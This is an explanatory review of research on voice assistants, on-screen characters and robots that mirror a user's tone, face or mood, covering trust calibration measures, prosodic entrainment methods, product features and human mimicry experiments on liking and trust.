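# Voice assistants and robots that mirror a user's mood, and whether people then trust them too much

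## What mirroring is and what it means to trust a machine the right amount

Some voice assistants, on-screen characters and robots adjust how they speak or move to resemble the person using them. Suppose a woman asks the assistant on her phone whether her father's cold remedy is safe with his blood-pressure tablets. He has already taken both, and she is speaking faster and higher than usual, with a shake in her voice. The assistant's synthetic voice becomes faster, higher and tenser to match. It calls the situation worrying and, in the same strained tone, tells her that the combination is safe. The tone does not affect whether that answer is true, but it may well affect how ready she is to act on it without ringing a pharmacist.

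Social psychologists have long studied how people copy one another, and automation researchers study why people rely on machines too much or too little. Both fields bear on whether a system that copies a user's mood makes the user trust it more than its record justifies. Three different findings are often treated as an answer: that people like the system more, that they say they trust it more, and that they follow its wrong answers more often. A system could produce any one of these effects without the others.

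### Mirroring and what people confuse it with

A system mirrors a user when it changes its voice, face, movement or wording to resemble what the user has just done. Affect mirroring is the mirroring of emotional signals, such as tone of voice or facial expression. In speech, most of it happens in prosody, which is the pitch, loudness, speed and rhythm of an utterance, not its words. People mirror each other without meaning to, which psychologists call the chameleon effect.

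Suppose the woman had asked the same question in a bored voice. A generally expressive assistant would have sounded just as lively as before, because its liveliness does not depend on her. A warm assistant would have been just as friendly and caring. A mirroring assistant would have sounded bored. Mirroring can also be unpleasant, since a system that copied an angry caller would sound angry.

Agreement concerns what the system asserts. An assistant could match the woman's worried tone while telling her that her fears are groundless, or endorse them all in a monotone. Agreement affects reliance even when the system doesn't match the user's tone. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) cites earlier work in which people scrutinised an AI's reasoning less when they agreed with its conclusion. In the question-answering contest of *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), teams consulted two AI systems. When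 one of them confirmed a team's wrong answer, the rate at which teams failed to take correct advice rose to 64.5%.

Summaries of the field often group mirroring with warmth and general expressiveness. *Feeling Machines* (2025), a survey of emotional AI, reports that users more readily trust an AI that offers comfort, mirrors their tone or smiles at suitable moments. Comfort is a form of warmth, and a smile may be either warmth or general expressiveness, so we can't learn much from this finding about how mirroring alone affects trust.

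### Trust, reliance and reliability

The most widely used definition of trust comes from a management paper, *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995). It defines trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions, in the expectation that the other party will do something important to the person trusting, whether or not that person can monitor them. Trust therefore requires something to be at stake. It also requires more than predictability, since a boss who always punishes people for bringing bad news is predictable, but nobody trusts him with bad news.

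In *Trust in automation*, a 2004 review that still frames much of the research, Lee and See applied the idea to machines and distinguished trust from reliance. Trust is an attitude, while reliance is something a person does, such as accepting an answer or leaving the autopilot on. In their account, beliefs about a machine influence trust, trust influences the intention to rely on it, and people act on that intention only if circumstances allow. An operator may trust a device but have no time to engage it, or find that engaging it takes more effort than it saves. Reliability is a property of the machine, meaning how often it is right, or does what it should, on the task at hand.

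People's opinion of an assistant can differ widely from how much they rely on it. In one experiment in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), participants rated an unhelpful assistant's reliability at 2.5 on a seven-point scale but still followed its advice on 61% of the final trials. In another, where participants received no feedback, they correctly estimated that the better assistant had made fewer false statements, but their reliance did not reflect this difference at all. A questionnaire would not have revealed this mismatch in either case.

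In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 experiments on AI advice and noted that people can express high trust in a system that aligns with them without any objective sign that they rely on it appropriately. Alignment there mostly means giving the same answers as the user, but the warning seems to apply at least as well to a system that answers in the user's own tone.

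### Why a matching tone might mislead

Mayer and colleagues attributed trust to three qualities that the truster perceives in the other party. Ability is the set of skills that gives the other party influence in a particular domain. It doesn't always carry over to other domains, so a gifted analyst may be bad at dealing with customers. Benevolence is the belief that the other party wants to do the truster good, apart from any selfish profit motive. Integrity is the belief that the other party keeps to principles the truster finds acceptable.

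The three can vary independently. The article gives the example of a mentor who means well but lacks ability because he does not understand the organisation. He may tell the wrong people the wrong things and damage the career of the person he wants to help.

A voice that shares the user's worry most obviously suggests benevolence. That inference has some basis between people, since a friend who sounds worried about someone probably cares about them, but it is shakier with a machine. Lee and See point out that automation has no intentions of its own and embodies those of its designers, though people may attribute motives to it once it speaks. Mayer and colleagues also proposed that perceived benevolence matters more as a relationship develops. If that holds for machines, a single laboratory session could understate the effect of mirroring over months of using a companion app.

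Mirroring gives no direct evidence of an assistant's ability. To match the woman's tone, the assistant only has to measure her pitch and speed and adjust its own, which it can do whether or not it has the right facts about blood-pressure tablets. When the task is to comfort someone, however, handling tone well is part of the ability. A user who feels at ease might also describe the problem more fully and so get a better answer. But if the question is factual and the answer is the same, a matched voice gives no reason to believe that answer more.

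Other cues of this sort do raise trust. Lee and See collected examples from early web research, where trust rose with cool colours, a balanced layout or a formal photograph of an article's author. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) ran a more controlled test in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*. They showed 179 people answers from three language models, now old, with explanations of varying length, and asked how likely each answer was to be correct. Longer explanations raised people's confidence in the answers but did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, participants scored 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 when they saw only the answer and a phrase stating how sure the model was. Mirroring could work the same way, though explanation length is only an analogy for it.

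Lee and See wrote in their review that, to maximise trust, designers should choose speech parameters that create a personality consistent with the user and the content. But in the same passage they cautioned that a machine presented as a conversational partner may raise false expectations. They advised designers to "design for appropriate trust not greater trust".

### Measuring whether trust is the right amount

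Lee and See use the term "calibration" for the match between a person's trust and a system's capabilities. Overtrust exceeds those capabilities, and distrust falls short of them. In one example of overtrust, the crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty did not intervene when the automated navigation failed, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. In an example of distrust, operators in paper mills rejected automated controllers that could have helped them. Lee and See add that trust should change when a system's capability does, a requirement they call resolution. A person whose trust hardly differs between a good system and a poor one has low resolution, even if their average level of trust is about right.

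For a system that gives answers, two simple quantities capture most of this:

- calibration gap = P(accept) − P(correct)
- discrimination = P(accept, given a right answer) − P(accept, given a wrong answer)

The calibration gap is how often the user accepts answers minus how often the system is right, so it is positive when the user accepts too many answers overall and negative when they accept too few. Steyvers and colleagues use the same term for the difference between people's confidence in an answer and the model's own confidence. Discrimination measures whether the user accepts correct answers more often than wrong ones. Both measures use acceptance as a stand-in for trust, so strictly they measure the calibration of reliance.

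In an invented example, an assistant is right 80% of the time. A trusting user accepts 90% of its right answers and 70% of its wrong ones. When the assistant mirrors the user's mood, those rates rise to 95% and 85%. A sceptical user accepts 50% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones without mirroring, and 75% and 35% with it.

| Invented user | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | All answers accepted | Calibration gap | Discrimination |
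|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ready truster, plain voice | 90% | 70% | 86% | +0.06 | 0.20 |
| Ready truster, mirroring | 95% | 85% | 93% | +0.13 | 0.10 |
| Sceptic, plain voice | 50% | 10% | 42% | −0.38 | 0.40 |
| Sceptic, mirroring | 75% | 35% | 67% | −0.13 | 0.40 |

In the plain voice, the ready truster accepts 90% of the assistant's right answers and 70% of its wrong ones. Because the assistant is right 80% of the time, overall acceptance is 0.8 × 0.90 + 0.2 × 0.70 = 0.86, which exceeds the assistant's reliability by 0.06. Mirroring doubles that gap and halves discrimination between right and wrong answers. Both measures are needed, since someone who accepted 80% of right answers and 80% of wrong ones would have a gap of zero but no discrimination.

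Even so, the two measures do not show whether the ready truster is worse off. Per hundred answers, mirroring leads this user to accept 17 wrong ones instead of 14 and to reject 4 right ones instead of 8, so total mistakes fall from 22 to 21. The change does harm only if accepting a wrong answer is more than a third worse than rejecting a right one, which is surely true for medicines but may not be for film recommendations. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) makes this point formally. It scores decisions by their payoff and separates the loss from following the AI too often or too seldom from the loss from following it on the wrong occasions.

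A second complication is that discrimination can drop even when a person is no worse at telling good advice from bad. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) applies signal detection theory to AI advice to separate this ability, called sensitivity, from the threshold of evidence at which the person says yes. Lowering the threshold alone pushes both acceptance rates towards 100% and narrows the difference between them. Under the theory's standard assumptions, a ready truster who became more lenient without losing sensitivity would accept 95% of right answers and about 81% of wrong ones, so discrimination would drop from 0.20 to about 0.14. In the invented case it drops to 0.10, so some sensitivity has been lost too. An experimenter who finds lower discrimination under mirroring therefore needs to check whether sensitivity or the threshold has changed, because the remedies differ.

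### When more trust is an improvement

With mirroring, the sceptic in the table accepts 35% of wrong answers instead of 10%, but is better calibrated. Discrimination stays at 0.40, the gap shrinks from −0.38 to −0.13, and total mistakes per hundred answers fall from 42 to 27. Overreliance means accepting the system's output when it is wrong. Here it rises while the user's decisions improve, so a rise in trust, or even in overreliance, is not in itself a fault.

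Sceptics of this kind are common in the data. In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) pooled ten datasets with over 41,000 judgements about subjects such as skin cancer, deepfakes and the truth of headlines. The AI was right 77% of the time. When it disagreed with a person's first judgement and was correct, people adopted its advice in only 34% of cases; when it disagreed and was wrong, they kept their own judgement in 80%. For those disagreements, the figures give a discrimination of 0.14 and a calibration gap of roughly −0.33. Similarly, teams in *AI, Take the Wheel* missed 3.9% of their opportunities for help, while the AI misled them on 1.7% of the occasions when they had started out correct.

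The effect of mirroring on calibration depends on how much the user already trusts the assistant. Mirroring might help a dermatologist who ignores good advice and harm a worried daughter who would have believed the assistant anyway. The average effect across both could be near zero.

### What a decisive experiment needs

To settle whether mirroring makes people trust a machine too much, an experiment has to vary the mirroring, use a system whose reliability is known, and measure what people do, each of which is harder than it sounds.

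To vary mirroring alone, the researcher must keep the answers, the wording and the basic voice identical across groups. The comparison group should hear an equally expressive voice that follows another participant's mood, because with a flat voice any difference might come from expressiveness. Ideally, the study also varies the system's reliability. Benk and Sokol (2026), in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, describe the usual test of appropriate trust as changing how trustworthy a system is and seeing whether people's reliance changes with it. Running that test with and without mirroring would show whether mirroring makes people less responsive to the difference between a reliable system and an unreliable one.

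To know how reliable an assistant is, researchers usually plant errors in its answers. In *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) inserted plausible falsehoods into a chatbot's replies while 77 people solved quizzes, summarised an article and planned a trip, and then measured how far the falsehoods influenced the finished work. A study needs enough errors to estimate how often each participant accepts one. An assistant that is right 80% of the time gives each participant only four wrong answers in twenty, which is little data for that estimate.

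When an experiment measures trust through behaviour, participants should commit to their own answer before they hear the system's. Otherwise, those who accept the system's answer may simply have agreed with it already. Raees and Papangelis found this two-step design in 20 of the 22 studies they reviewed. Participants should also have something to lose if the answer is wrong, because trust involves vulnerability and without it the experiment measures only compliance.

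Even large records of ordinary use cannot replace such a design. In *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, Biswas and Lin (2026) classified 489,283 exchanges with chatbots by whether the user accepted, checked or challenged an answer. These labels show what users visibly did, but not what they privately believed or whether they should have accepted the answer.

Benk and Sokol object to the whole approach on more basic grounds, because calibration assumes that someone can say which outputs are correct. Someone can say whether a cold remedy is safe with a blood-pressure tablet, but there is mostly no correct answer to whether to forgive a brother or leave a job, and a system may change what the user wants while discussing it. People bring such questions to a companion in the moods a machine might mirror, and nobody can compute either measure for those conversations.

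## How machines copy a user's voice, face and mood

Voice systems can mirror their users in two ways. Older systems measure a few properties of speech and apply a formula that anyone can read. Newer ones use a single neural network that takes in sound and produces sound, with no formula for how the user's tone should affect the reply.

### Measuring one voice and adjusting another

A traditional voice assistant transcribes speech, composes a reply as text and reads it aloud. The transcript records only the words, so the user's prosody is lost. In *Implementing acoustic-prosodic entrainment in a conversational avatar*, Levitan, Beňuš and colleagues kept this information by also analysing the recording directly. While the speech recogniser identifies the words, a script measures average pitch in hertz and average loudness in decibels. The system calculates speaking rate by dividing the number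 of syllables by the length of the utterance. It then adds instructions to the reply text that set the synthetic voice's speed, loudness or pitch. The measuring takes less time than the recognition, so it doesn't delay the answer.

The team designed the English version of their system to match the user's actual speaking rate and loudness. It could not always do so, because a synthetic voice that matched a whisper would be inaudible. The team therefore set a range within which the voice sounded normal and moved any target outside that range to the nearest limit, so a whispering user would get a quiet but audible reply.

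Pitch is harder to match directly, since a deep synthetic voice would sound absurd at a six-year-old's pitch. The system can instead copy changes, so that if the child's voice rises a tenth above its usual pitch, the system raises its own by a tenth. Levitan and colleagues did this for speaking rate in the Spanish and Slovak versions of their system, and Gálvez, Gravano and colleagues (2020) wrote it as a general rule for rate, pitch and loudness in *An empirical study of the effect of acoustic-prosodic entrainment*. Both teams used their systems in a card game where players choose between two advisers, and the results differed by feature and by language.

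### Three kinds of similarity

Copying a speaker's values, such as speaking rate, produces a different kind of resemblance from copying changes in those values. Researchers on entrainment distinguish three kinds. Proximity means that two speakers have similar values over the whole conversation, for instance both speaking at about four syllables a second. Convergence means that they grow more similar over time, as when one starts at five syllables a second, the other at four, and both end near four and a half. Synchrony means that their values rise and fall together, so that when one speeds up, so does the other, even if one always talks much faster.

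Gálvez and colleagues built their system for synchrony. In words, their rule is:

change in the system's voice = policy × (user's current value − user's baseline) / baseline

The policy is 1 for a voice that entrains, 0 for a static voice, which ignores the user, and −1 for one that disentrains. The baseline is the user's average in the previous round of the game. In the team's example, a user who averaged 4.0 syllables a second asks the next question at 4.8, which is 20% faster. An entraining voice then speeds up by 20%, a static voice does not change and a disentraining voice slows down by 20%.

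The table adds an invented default speed of 5.0 syllables a second for the synthetic voice, and a second, faster question.

| User's rate (baseline 4.0) | Entraining voice | Static voice | Disentraining voice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.8 | +20%, so 6.0 | 0%, so 5.0 | −20%, so 4.0 |
| 5.4 | +35%, capped at +25%, so 6.25 | 0%, so 5.0 | −35%, capped at −25%, so 3.75 |

When the user speaks at 4.8 syllables a second, the static voice is closest to that speed. The entraining voice, which has sped up to 6.0, is furthest from it because it copies the change in the user's speed rather than the speed itself. The user may notice that the assistant speeds up when they do, or may just think it talks too fast.

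Because the baseline moves, the entraining voice responds to departures from how the person has lately been speaking. Suppose the user speaks at 4.8 syllables a second for two rounds in a row. The voice speeds up by 20% in the first round, but by the second the baseline has risen to 4.8, so the voice returns to its default. A low mood that lasted all week would likewise soon become the baseline. Gálvez and colleagues also point out that a person whose voice never varies would hear the same thing under all three policies.

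Without caps, an odd measurement or a sudden shout could distort the synthetic voice. Gálvez and colleagues capped changes at 25% for rate, 10% for pitch and 5% for loudness, limits they chose by ear. Because decibels are a logarithmic scale, a 5% change to a voice at 60 decibels is 3 decibels, or about double the acoustic power. The limits on rate and loudness were wide enough for more than nine turns in ten, but about one turn in six went past the pitch cap, so players whose pitch jumped the most got a weaker copy than the rule called for.

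Even within the caps, a synthetic voice may not match the formula's targets exactly. Before their experiment, Gálvez and colleagues generated 11,978 audio files and measured them. Pitch matched its targets almost exactly and loudness came close, but speaking rate was less accurate. Levitan and colleagues found that the features also affect one another. Changing the speed of a finished recording could shift its pitch by tens of hertz, and changing the pitch through markup could alter loudness by about 3 decibels. A study meant to vary only speed may therefore also vary pitch slightly.

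### Speech-to-speech models

A speech-to-speech model does not need the second route, because it never has to reduce the user's voice to a transcript. It usually converts sound into small numerical units and learns from large amounts of recorded speech which units tend to follow which. Software then turns the units the model produces back into sound. *Voice Agents*, a survey of the field by Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026), describes one such system, SpiRit-LM, whose expressive version has dedicated units for pitch and style alongside those for words.

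A model trained on recorded conversations can match a user's tone without any written rule. People in conversation tend to entrain, or shift towards each other's way of speaking, and the model could pick up the habit. It could equally well learn to stay calm when a user shouts, from recordings of call-centre workers doing the same with customers. Developers then adjust the model with further training and written instructions, so its behaviour is a mixture of learned habits and later adjustments that nobody specified in full.

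Xu and colleagues say that this design makes the model's decision-making less visible. In the older pipeline, a researcher can set the mirroring policy to zero and know that the mirroring has stopped. A speech-to-speech model has no such setting, so researchers have to test for mirroring by asking the same question in several tones of voice and measuring the replies.

According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Live* (2026), the original ChatGPT Voice chained three models together, and its successor handled audio within one model but had to wait for the user to stop speaking. GPT-Live, released in July 2026, is "full-duplex", meaning it listens and speaks at the same time. It decides many times a second whether to talk, wait, interrupt or use a tool, and it can say "mhmm" while the user is still talking.

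GPT-Live also passes harder questions to a separate model and speaks the answer when it arrives, so the facts in a reply may come from a different model than the manner of speaking. If the woman in the earlier example asked such a system about the cold remedy, the sympathy in its voice could come from a model that did not check the medicines.

### What current products do with a user's tone

Google makes the most explicit claim of mirroring. Its voice service for developers has an optional feature called affective dialog, which, according to Google Cloud's *Gemini Live API overview*, "adapts response style and tone to match the user's input expression". Google's other descriptions are less definite. In Google's *Live API capabilities guide*, the feature lets the Gemini model adapt its response style to the user's expression and tone, and in Google Cloud's *Configure Gemini capabilities*,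 the model only "attempts to understand and respond" based on them. Google does not say whether matching a sad voice means sounding sad or sounding suitably gentle. Developers have to switch the feature on, so researchers can compare the same model with and without it.

Amazon reported in the technical paper for its first Nova Sonic model that the generated speech adapts to the tone and style of the user's input. The published examples include both mirroring a user's mood and countering it. In an example from GeekWire, a technology news site, an excited caller might hear a more upbeat voice, while an angry caller might hear a calm, steady one. In Amazon's own example, a customer planning a trip to Hawaii goes from excited to worried about the cost, and the assistant becomes more reassuring instead of sounding worried too. AWS's *Nova Sonic* model card gives September 14, 2026 as that model's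 end-of-life date. Its successor is Nova 2 Sonic, and AWS's *Introducing Amazon Nova 2 Sonic* describes the purpose of the line as adapting speech to how users say something as well as to what they say.

OpenAI's documents mostly describe responding to emotion without copying it. OpenAI said in *Advancing voice intelligence with new models in the API* (2026) that its GPT-Realtime-2 model could speak calmly while resolving a problem, empathetically to a frustrated user and in an upbeat way when confirming a success. With GPT-Live, the developer largely decides how the assistant responds to emotion. The starting template in OpenAI's *Prompting GPT-Live* tells the assistant to be calm and friendly, keep an unhurried pace, acknowledge frustration briefly and move on to the next helpful step, so an assistant that followed it would not speed up for a panicking caller.

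Other sample instructions in the same guide come closer to mirroring. One describes a friend whose small giggle at a funny story grows into helpless laughter when the other person plays along. Another describes an encouraging coach who makes eight to twelve small listening sounds in half a minute. A third, for a fractions tutor, tells the assistant to keep its "mm-hm" neutral about whether the pupil's answer is right. This is sensible, since a pupil could easily mistake a warm "mm-hm" for a yes.

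OpenAI's guide for its Realtime models gives "Mirror the user" as an example of an instruction to avoid. OpenAI considers it too broad because the model may respond to a foreign accent by switching languages. The warning isn't about mood, but it shows how loosely a speech model may interpret an instruction to mirror.

xAI gives developers less say over how its assistant sounds. According to xAI's *Prompting Guide*, the written instructions for its Grok Realtime system control what the assistant says and not the sound of the voice. The company advises developers to leave out instructions about switching emotion in the audio, or to rewrite them as rules about wording.

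An assistant can match a user's speed and pitch changes in a voice that sounds nothing like the user's. In ChatGPT, GPT-Live uses preset voices, with safeguards to prevent it from imitating a real person. Developers can use custom voices in their own products. OpenAI offers eligible developers a custom voice made from a recording, and Google Cloud lets developers replicate a custom voice for a session.

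### What the published tests measure

These are mostly descriptions of what a product is meant to do, and the accompanying test results rarely measure tone. When OpenAI launched GPT-Live in ChatGPT, people compared it with the previous voice mode in conversations of five to ten minutes and strongly preferred it. They judged turn-taking, interruptions, flow and naturalness. OpenAI's *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API* (2026) reports a gain of 30 percentage points over GPT-Realtime-2.1 on Full Duplex Bench, which scores how a model handles pauses, interruptions and listening sounds. The remaining tests cover customer-service tasks, the use of tools and speed of reply. A model could do well on all of them without detecting that a caller was upset.

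OpenAI's *GPT-Live System Card* (2026) includes a test of how safely the model responds to signs of emotional reliance on AI. On deliberately difficult recordings from real users, GPT-Live-1 scored 0.82 and its predecessor scored 0.88, a difference that was not statistically significant. The card has no score for whether the model recognised the user's emotion from their voice or adopted their tone.

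A useful test would keep the words constant and vary the voice. An actor could say "I've just heard from the hospital" once with relief, once with dread and once flatly. The testers would measure the pitch, speed and loudness of each reply to see whether the model copies these features of the actor's voice. They would also ask listeners what emotion they heard in the reply, to see whether it suits the actor's feeling, since a model can reply suitably without copying anything.

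### Heads and faces

With an on-screen character, the simplest form of mirroring is to replay the user's head movements. A headset or camera records how far the head nods, turns and tilts, many times a second. The software stores these angles and applies them to the character's head after a fixed delay:

character's head position at time t = user's head position at time t − d

Here d is the delay, typically a few seconds. With almost no delay, the user would probably notice the copying at once.

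The method copies movements regardless of what anyone is saying. If the woman nods as she tells an on-screen adviser, "It's only a cold remedy, so it can't hurt," the adviser nods back a few seconds later, and she may well take this as agreement. Because a nod carries more meaning than a change of speed, an experiment on copied head movements may partly measure the effect of apparent agreement.

Copying a face takes more processing than copying speech. Software finds points such as the corners of the mouth and the ends of the eyebrows, estimates how far each has moved from its resting position, and moves the character's face to match, often with smaller and smoother movements. A robot with only a few motors in its face can copy raised eyebrows but perhaps not tightened lips. Like the rule for speech, this method doesn't require the system to identify what the person feels, so it copies a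 polite smile the same way as a happy one.

Many robots and characters instead use a classifier, a program that sorts inputs into categories, to give the user's face or voice a label such as "sad". The system then looks up what to display for that label. If the designer has chosen a sad display for a sad user, the result is affect mirroring. A robot that looks concerned when the user is sad, or calm when the user is angry, responds to the emotion without mirroring it. An observer, or a researcher with only a short description of the robot, could find it hard to tell a sad face from a concerned one.

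### How much a face or voice reveals

A system can copy a signal without inferring what the person feels, though it may measure the signal badly. Choosing an expression from an emotion label does depend on inferring feelings, and some laws restrict that kind of inference.

Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues (2019) reviewed the evidence on facial expressions of emotion in *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered*. They found that people smile when happy and scowl when angry more often than chance would predict. But the way people express an emotion varies a great deal between cultures, situations and even individuals in the same situation. Similar facial movements can go with different emotions, and people often scowl for reasons unrelated to emotion, such as concentrating or having the sun in their eyes.

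Voices can be misread in a similar way. People tend to speak faster, higher and louder both when they are angry and when they are delighted. The woman asking about the cold remedy might sound breathless because she is frightened or because she has just run upstairs. A language model can use her words to help work out which, but then we learn little from a correct guess about how well it understood her voice.

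Developers usually train and test emotion classifiers on recordings that actors performed or that other people labelled. An accuracy score of 90% therefore means that the program's answers matched the actors' instructions or the labellers' opinions nine times in ten, and these may differ from what the people in the recordings felt.

Even a fairly good classifier is often wrong when it flags a rare emotion. If 50 of a helpline's 1,000 callers were frightened, a program that detected 80% of them and wrongly flagged 10% of the others would flag 40 people who were frightened and 95 who were not. If it used a worried or soothing voice with everyone it flagged, about seven in ten of those callers would hear that voice by mistake. A system that only matched each caller's speed and pitch would avoid these false labels, but it would speed up for a caller who had just run upstairs as well as for a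 frightened one.

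## Experiments on people who are copied by other people

Much of the case for expecting people to trust a machine that mirrors them comes from experiments in which one person copied another. Some measured the person who copied, and others measured the person who was copied. The user of a mirroring assistant is being copied, so findings about people who copy others don't carry over directly, though writers often cite both kinds together.

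### The chameleon effect

*The Chameleon Effect* (Chartrand and Bargh, 1999) gave the chameleon effect its name and described three experiments with psychology students at New York University. Only the second tested how being copied affects a person.

In the first experiment, 35 students each took turns describing magazine photographs with two strangers in succession, both of whom were secretly helping the researchers. One helper kept rubbing their face and the other kept shaking a foot, and only one of them smiled. The camera filmed only the student, so the people who later counted the student's movements could not tell what the helper had been doing. Students smiled 1.03 times a minute with the smiling helper and 0.36 times with the other. They also rubbed their faces more with the face-rubber and shook their feet more with the foot-shaker, though the difference for feet narrowly missed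 statistical significance (p = .06). When asked afterwards, no student mentioned noticing either habit. Students copied the habits of the unsmiling helpers about as much as those of the smiling ones, which Chartrand and Bargh took as a sign that copying does not depend on wanting to be liked.

The second experiment reversed the roles. A helper described photographs with each of 72 students for 15 minutes. She copied the posture, movements and mannerisms of 37 students and sat in a relaxed, neutral position with the other 35. With both groups, she kept a neutral face and avoided eye contact. On nine-point scales, the students she had copied rated her likability at 6.62, against 5.91 from the others, and the smoothness of the conversation at 6.76, against 6.02. The gap in liking is a little over half a standard deviation, so the two groups' ratings overlapped a great deal. One copied student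 noticed that the helper had crossed her legs too, and thought it normal. The questionnaire had no questions about whether the students trusted the helper or thought her competent.

The third experiment again studied the people who copy. A helper rubbed her face and shook her foot in front of 50 students, who then filled in a personality questionnaire. Students who scored high on perspective-taking, the habit of imagining how things look to someone else, rubbed their faces 1.30 times a minute, compared with 0.85 for low scorers. They also shook their feet slightly more. Scores for sympathy made no difference. Every student saw both mannerisms and there was no comparison session, so good perspective-takers may simply fidget more.

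### Tips and negotiations

People can easily tell a researcher that someone is likable, so other researchers looked for effects on behavior. In the best-known of these studies, *Mimicry for money* (van Baaren and colleagues, 2003), a waitress repeated the orders of half her customers word for word. According to Loose Wire Blog's *Copy the customer, get a bigger tip* (2003), which relayed a news report in *Nature*, the other customers heard something positive such as "Coming right up!" Repeating the order almost doubled the average tip, to nearly three guilders (about $1.20 at the time). A second experiment added a baseline, the average tip before the study began, and customers whose orders were repeated tipped more than that too.

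Repeating an order copies the customer's words, but it also shows that the waitress heard correctly. To separate these effects, van Baaren ran a follow-up in which servers confirmed some orders in other ways, such as writing them down in front of the customer. Repeating the words still brought larger tips than a paraphrase or a written note, so reassurance about the order cannot be the whole explanation.

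Tips measure generosity or satisfaction more than trust, though, because customers leave them after eating, when they no longer depend on the waitress for anything. *Copycat waitresses get bigger tips* (Whitfield, 2003) reported that copied diners were also more generous to other people, so the generosity may not be specific to the person who copied them. A study of selling comes closer to testing persuasion. People whose posture and speech a salesperson had copied rated a product higher and consumed more of it, according to *Chameleons and copycats* (2008), a news summary of the research.

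Maddux, Mullen and Galinsky (2007), in *Chameleons bake bigger pies and take bigger pieces*, measured trust directly. They told some business students to copy their opponent's mannerisms in a negotiation, subtly enough that the opponent would not notice. In their first study, 52 pairs bargained for points over the terms of a job. Pairs with a copier earned an average of 12,512 points between them, compared with 11,739 for pairs without one. Most of the extra went to the copier, but the person being copied did no worse than usual.

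In the second study, 31 pairs negotiated the sale of a petrol station. The buyer could pay at most $500,000 and the seller needed at least $553,000, so no price could satisfy both. They could still reach a deal if the seller admitted to needing a job later, because the buyer was looking for managers. Ten of the 15 pairs in which the buyer copied the seller found such a deal, compared with 2 of the 16 other pairs. With so few pairs, the true advantage of copying could plausibly be from about 25 to 83 percentage points.

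After the negotiation, both sides rated how much they had trusted and liked each other and how much rapport they had felt. Of the six ratings, only the seller's trust in the buyer rose with the amount of copying. Statistically, this trust accounted for the link between copying and deals. But a seller who has just secured both a sale and a job has good reason to report having trusted the buyer, whatever they felt at the time. Buyers also estimated their own copying, and they may have found it easier to copy sellers they were already getting on well with.

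In the successful deals, trust helped the seller, who revealed something sensitive and got what they needed. A less scrupulous buyer might have used the same information to force the price down. Eight pairs settled below the seller's minimum, which is roughly what misplaced trust would look like in this game. Maddux and colleagues don't say how many of those eight buyers were copying, but it can't have been more than five, since only five of the copying pairs failed to find an acceptable deal.

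The same team ran a further study in which 56 pairs negotiated over a single issue, so any gain for one side was a loss for the other. Copying had no significant effect on the outcome. It seems to have helped in negotiations where the two sides had useful information to share, which fits the idea that copying makes people more forthcoming rather than more willing to accept worse terms.

### Why being copied might please people

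Similarity is the most obvious explanation. Chartrand and Bargh cite earlier researchers who thought that copied movements convey "I am like you", and people tend to like those who resemble them. Bretter and colleagues (2023) similarly write in *The effect of non-verbal mimicry on evaluations* that a person with a matching posture comes across more favourably. For this explanation to hold, people would have to register the resemblance unconsciously, since hardly anyone in these experiments noticed the copying.

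People may also find someone who copies them easier to predict. Diana (2026), in *Interactional beings*, a doctoral thesis from Leiden University, argues that people copy partly to anticipate what others will do. She mainly discusses the benefit to the copier, but adds that animals that copy each other's play faces may also become more predictable to their partners. On this view, a copied person relaxes because the copier surprises them less. This would explain why conversations felt smoother in Chartrand and Bargh's second experiment, though they did not measure prediction.

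A third possibility is that copying signals a wish to get along. People who strongly want to bond with others copy more, as Maddux and colleagues note in their review of earlier work, so being copied is some evidence of goodwill. Many psychologists therefore call mimicry "social glue". This explanation is the most closely connected to trust, because goodwill is what Mayer and colleagues called benevolence. But being copied is weaker evidence of goodwill when the copier has another motive. The buyers in the petrol-station study copied because written instructions told them it would get them a better deal.

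People may also be put off by the absence of copying more than they are pleased by copying. People copy each other a good deal in ordinary conversation, and someone who never moves in response may seem cold. In Chartrand and Bargh's second experiment, the comparison was a helper who sat in a neutral pose and avoided the student's eyes for a quarter of an hour. Nobody measured how much students would have liked her in a normal conversation, so the gap in the ratings might reflect a dislike of stillness. The tipping research offers some evidence for both effects. Repeating orders raised tips above the baseline, and according to a passage quoted in the blog post *Winning Friends* (2013), deliberately avoiding repetition reduced them.

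### Copying smiles, sadness and anger

Most of these experiments involved posture, fidgeting or words. Copying an emotional expression can cause a problem that copying crossed legs does not, because someone who copies a scowl is also scowling at the other person. The psychologists Ursula Hess and Agneta Fischer argue that people therefore copy emotions selectively. They say that people first interpret an expression in its context, then copy it if doing so would help the two of them get along, and that copying then makes them feel closer.

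The account predicts that people will copy smiles more than anger, friends more than strangers, and partners more than rivals. *Smile and the World Smiles (and Trusts) With You* (Olszanowski, Tołopiło and Hess, 2025) reviews evidence for all three patterns. The account fits poorly with Chartrand and Bargh's view that copying happens automatically and without any goal, although the foot-shaking they studied may carry too little meaning for the goal to matter.

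Olszanowski and colleagues then ran three experiments to test whether copying someone's expression affects how much a person trusts them. Participants watched six-second videos of faces turning happy, sad or angry. In the first and third experiments, electrodes recorded activity in the muscles that raise the corners of the mouth and those that lower the brows. Participants counted as copying a happy face if they smiled more than they frowned, and a sad or angry face if they frowned more than they smiled. In the first two experiments, participants rated how trustworthy each person looked. In the third, they decided how many of six points to entrust to that person.

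| Face in the video | Trustworthiness, experiment 1 (7-point scale) | Trustworthiness, experiment 2 (7-point scale) | Points entrusted, experiment 3 (0 to 6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Happy | 4.68 | 4.84 | 3.31 |
| Sad | 3.71 | 3.73 | 2.70 |
| Angry | 2.86 | 2.91 | 2.38 |

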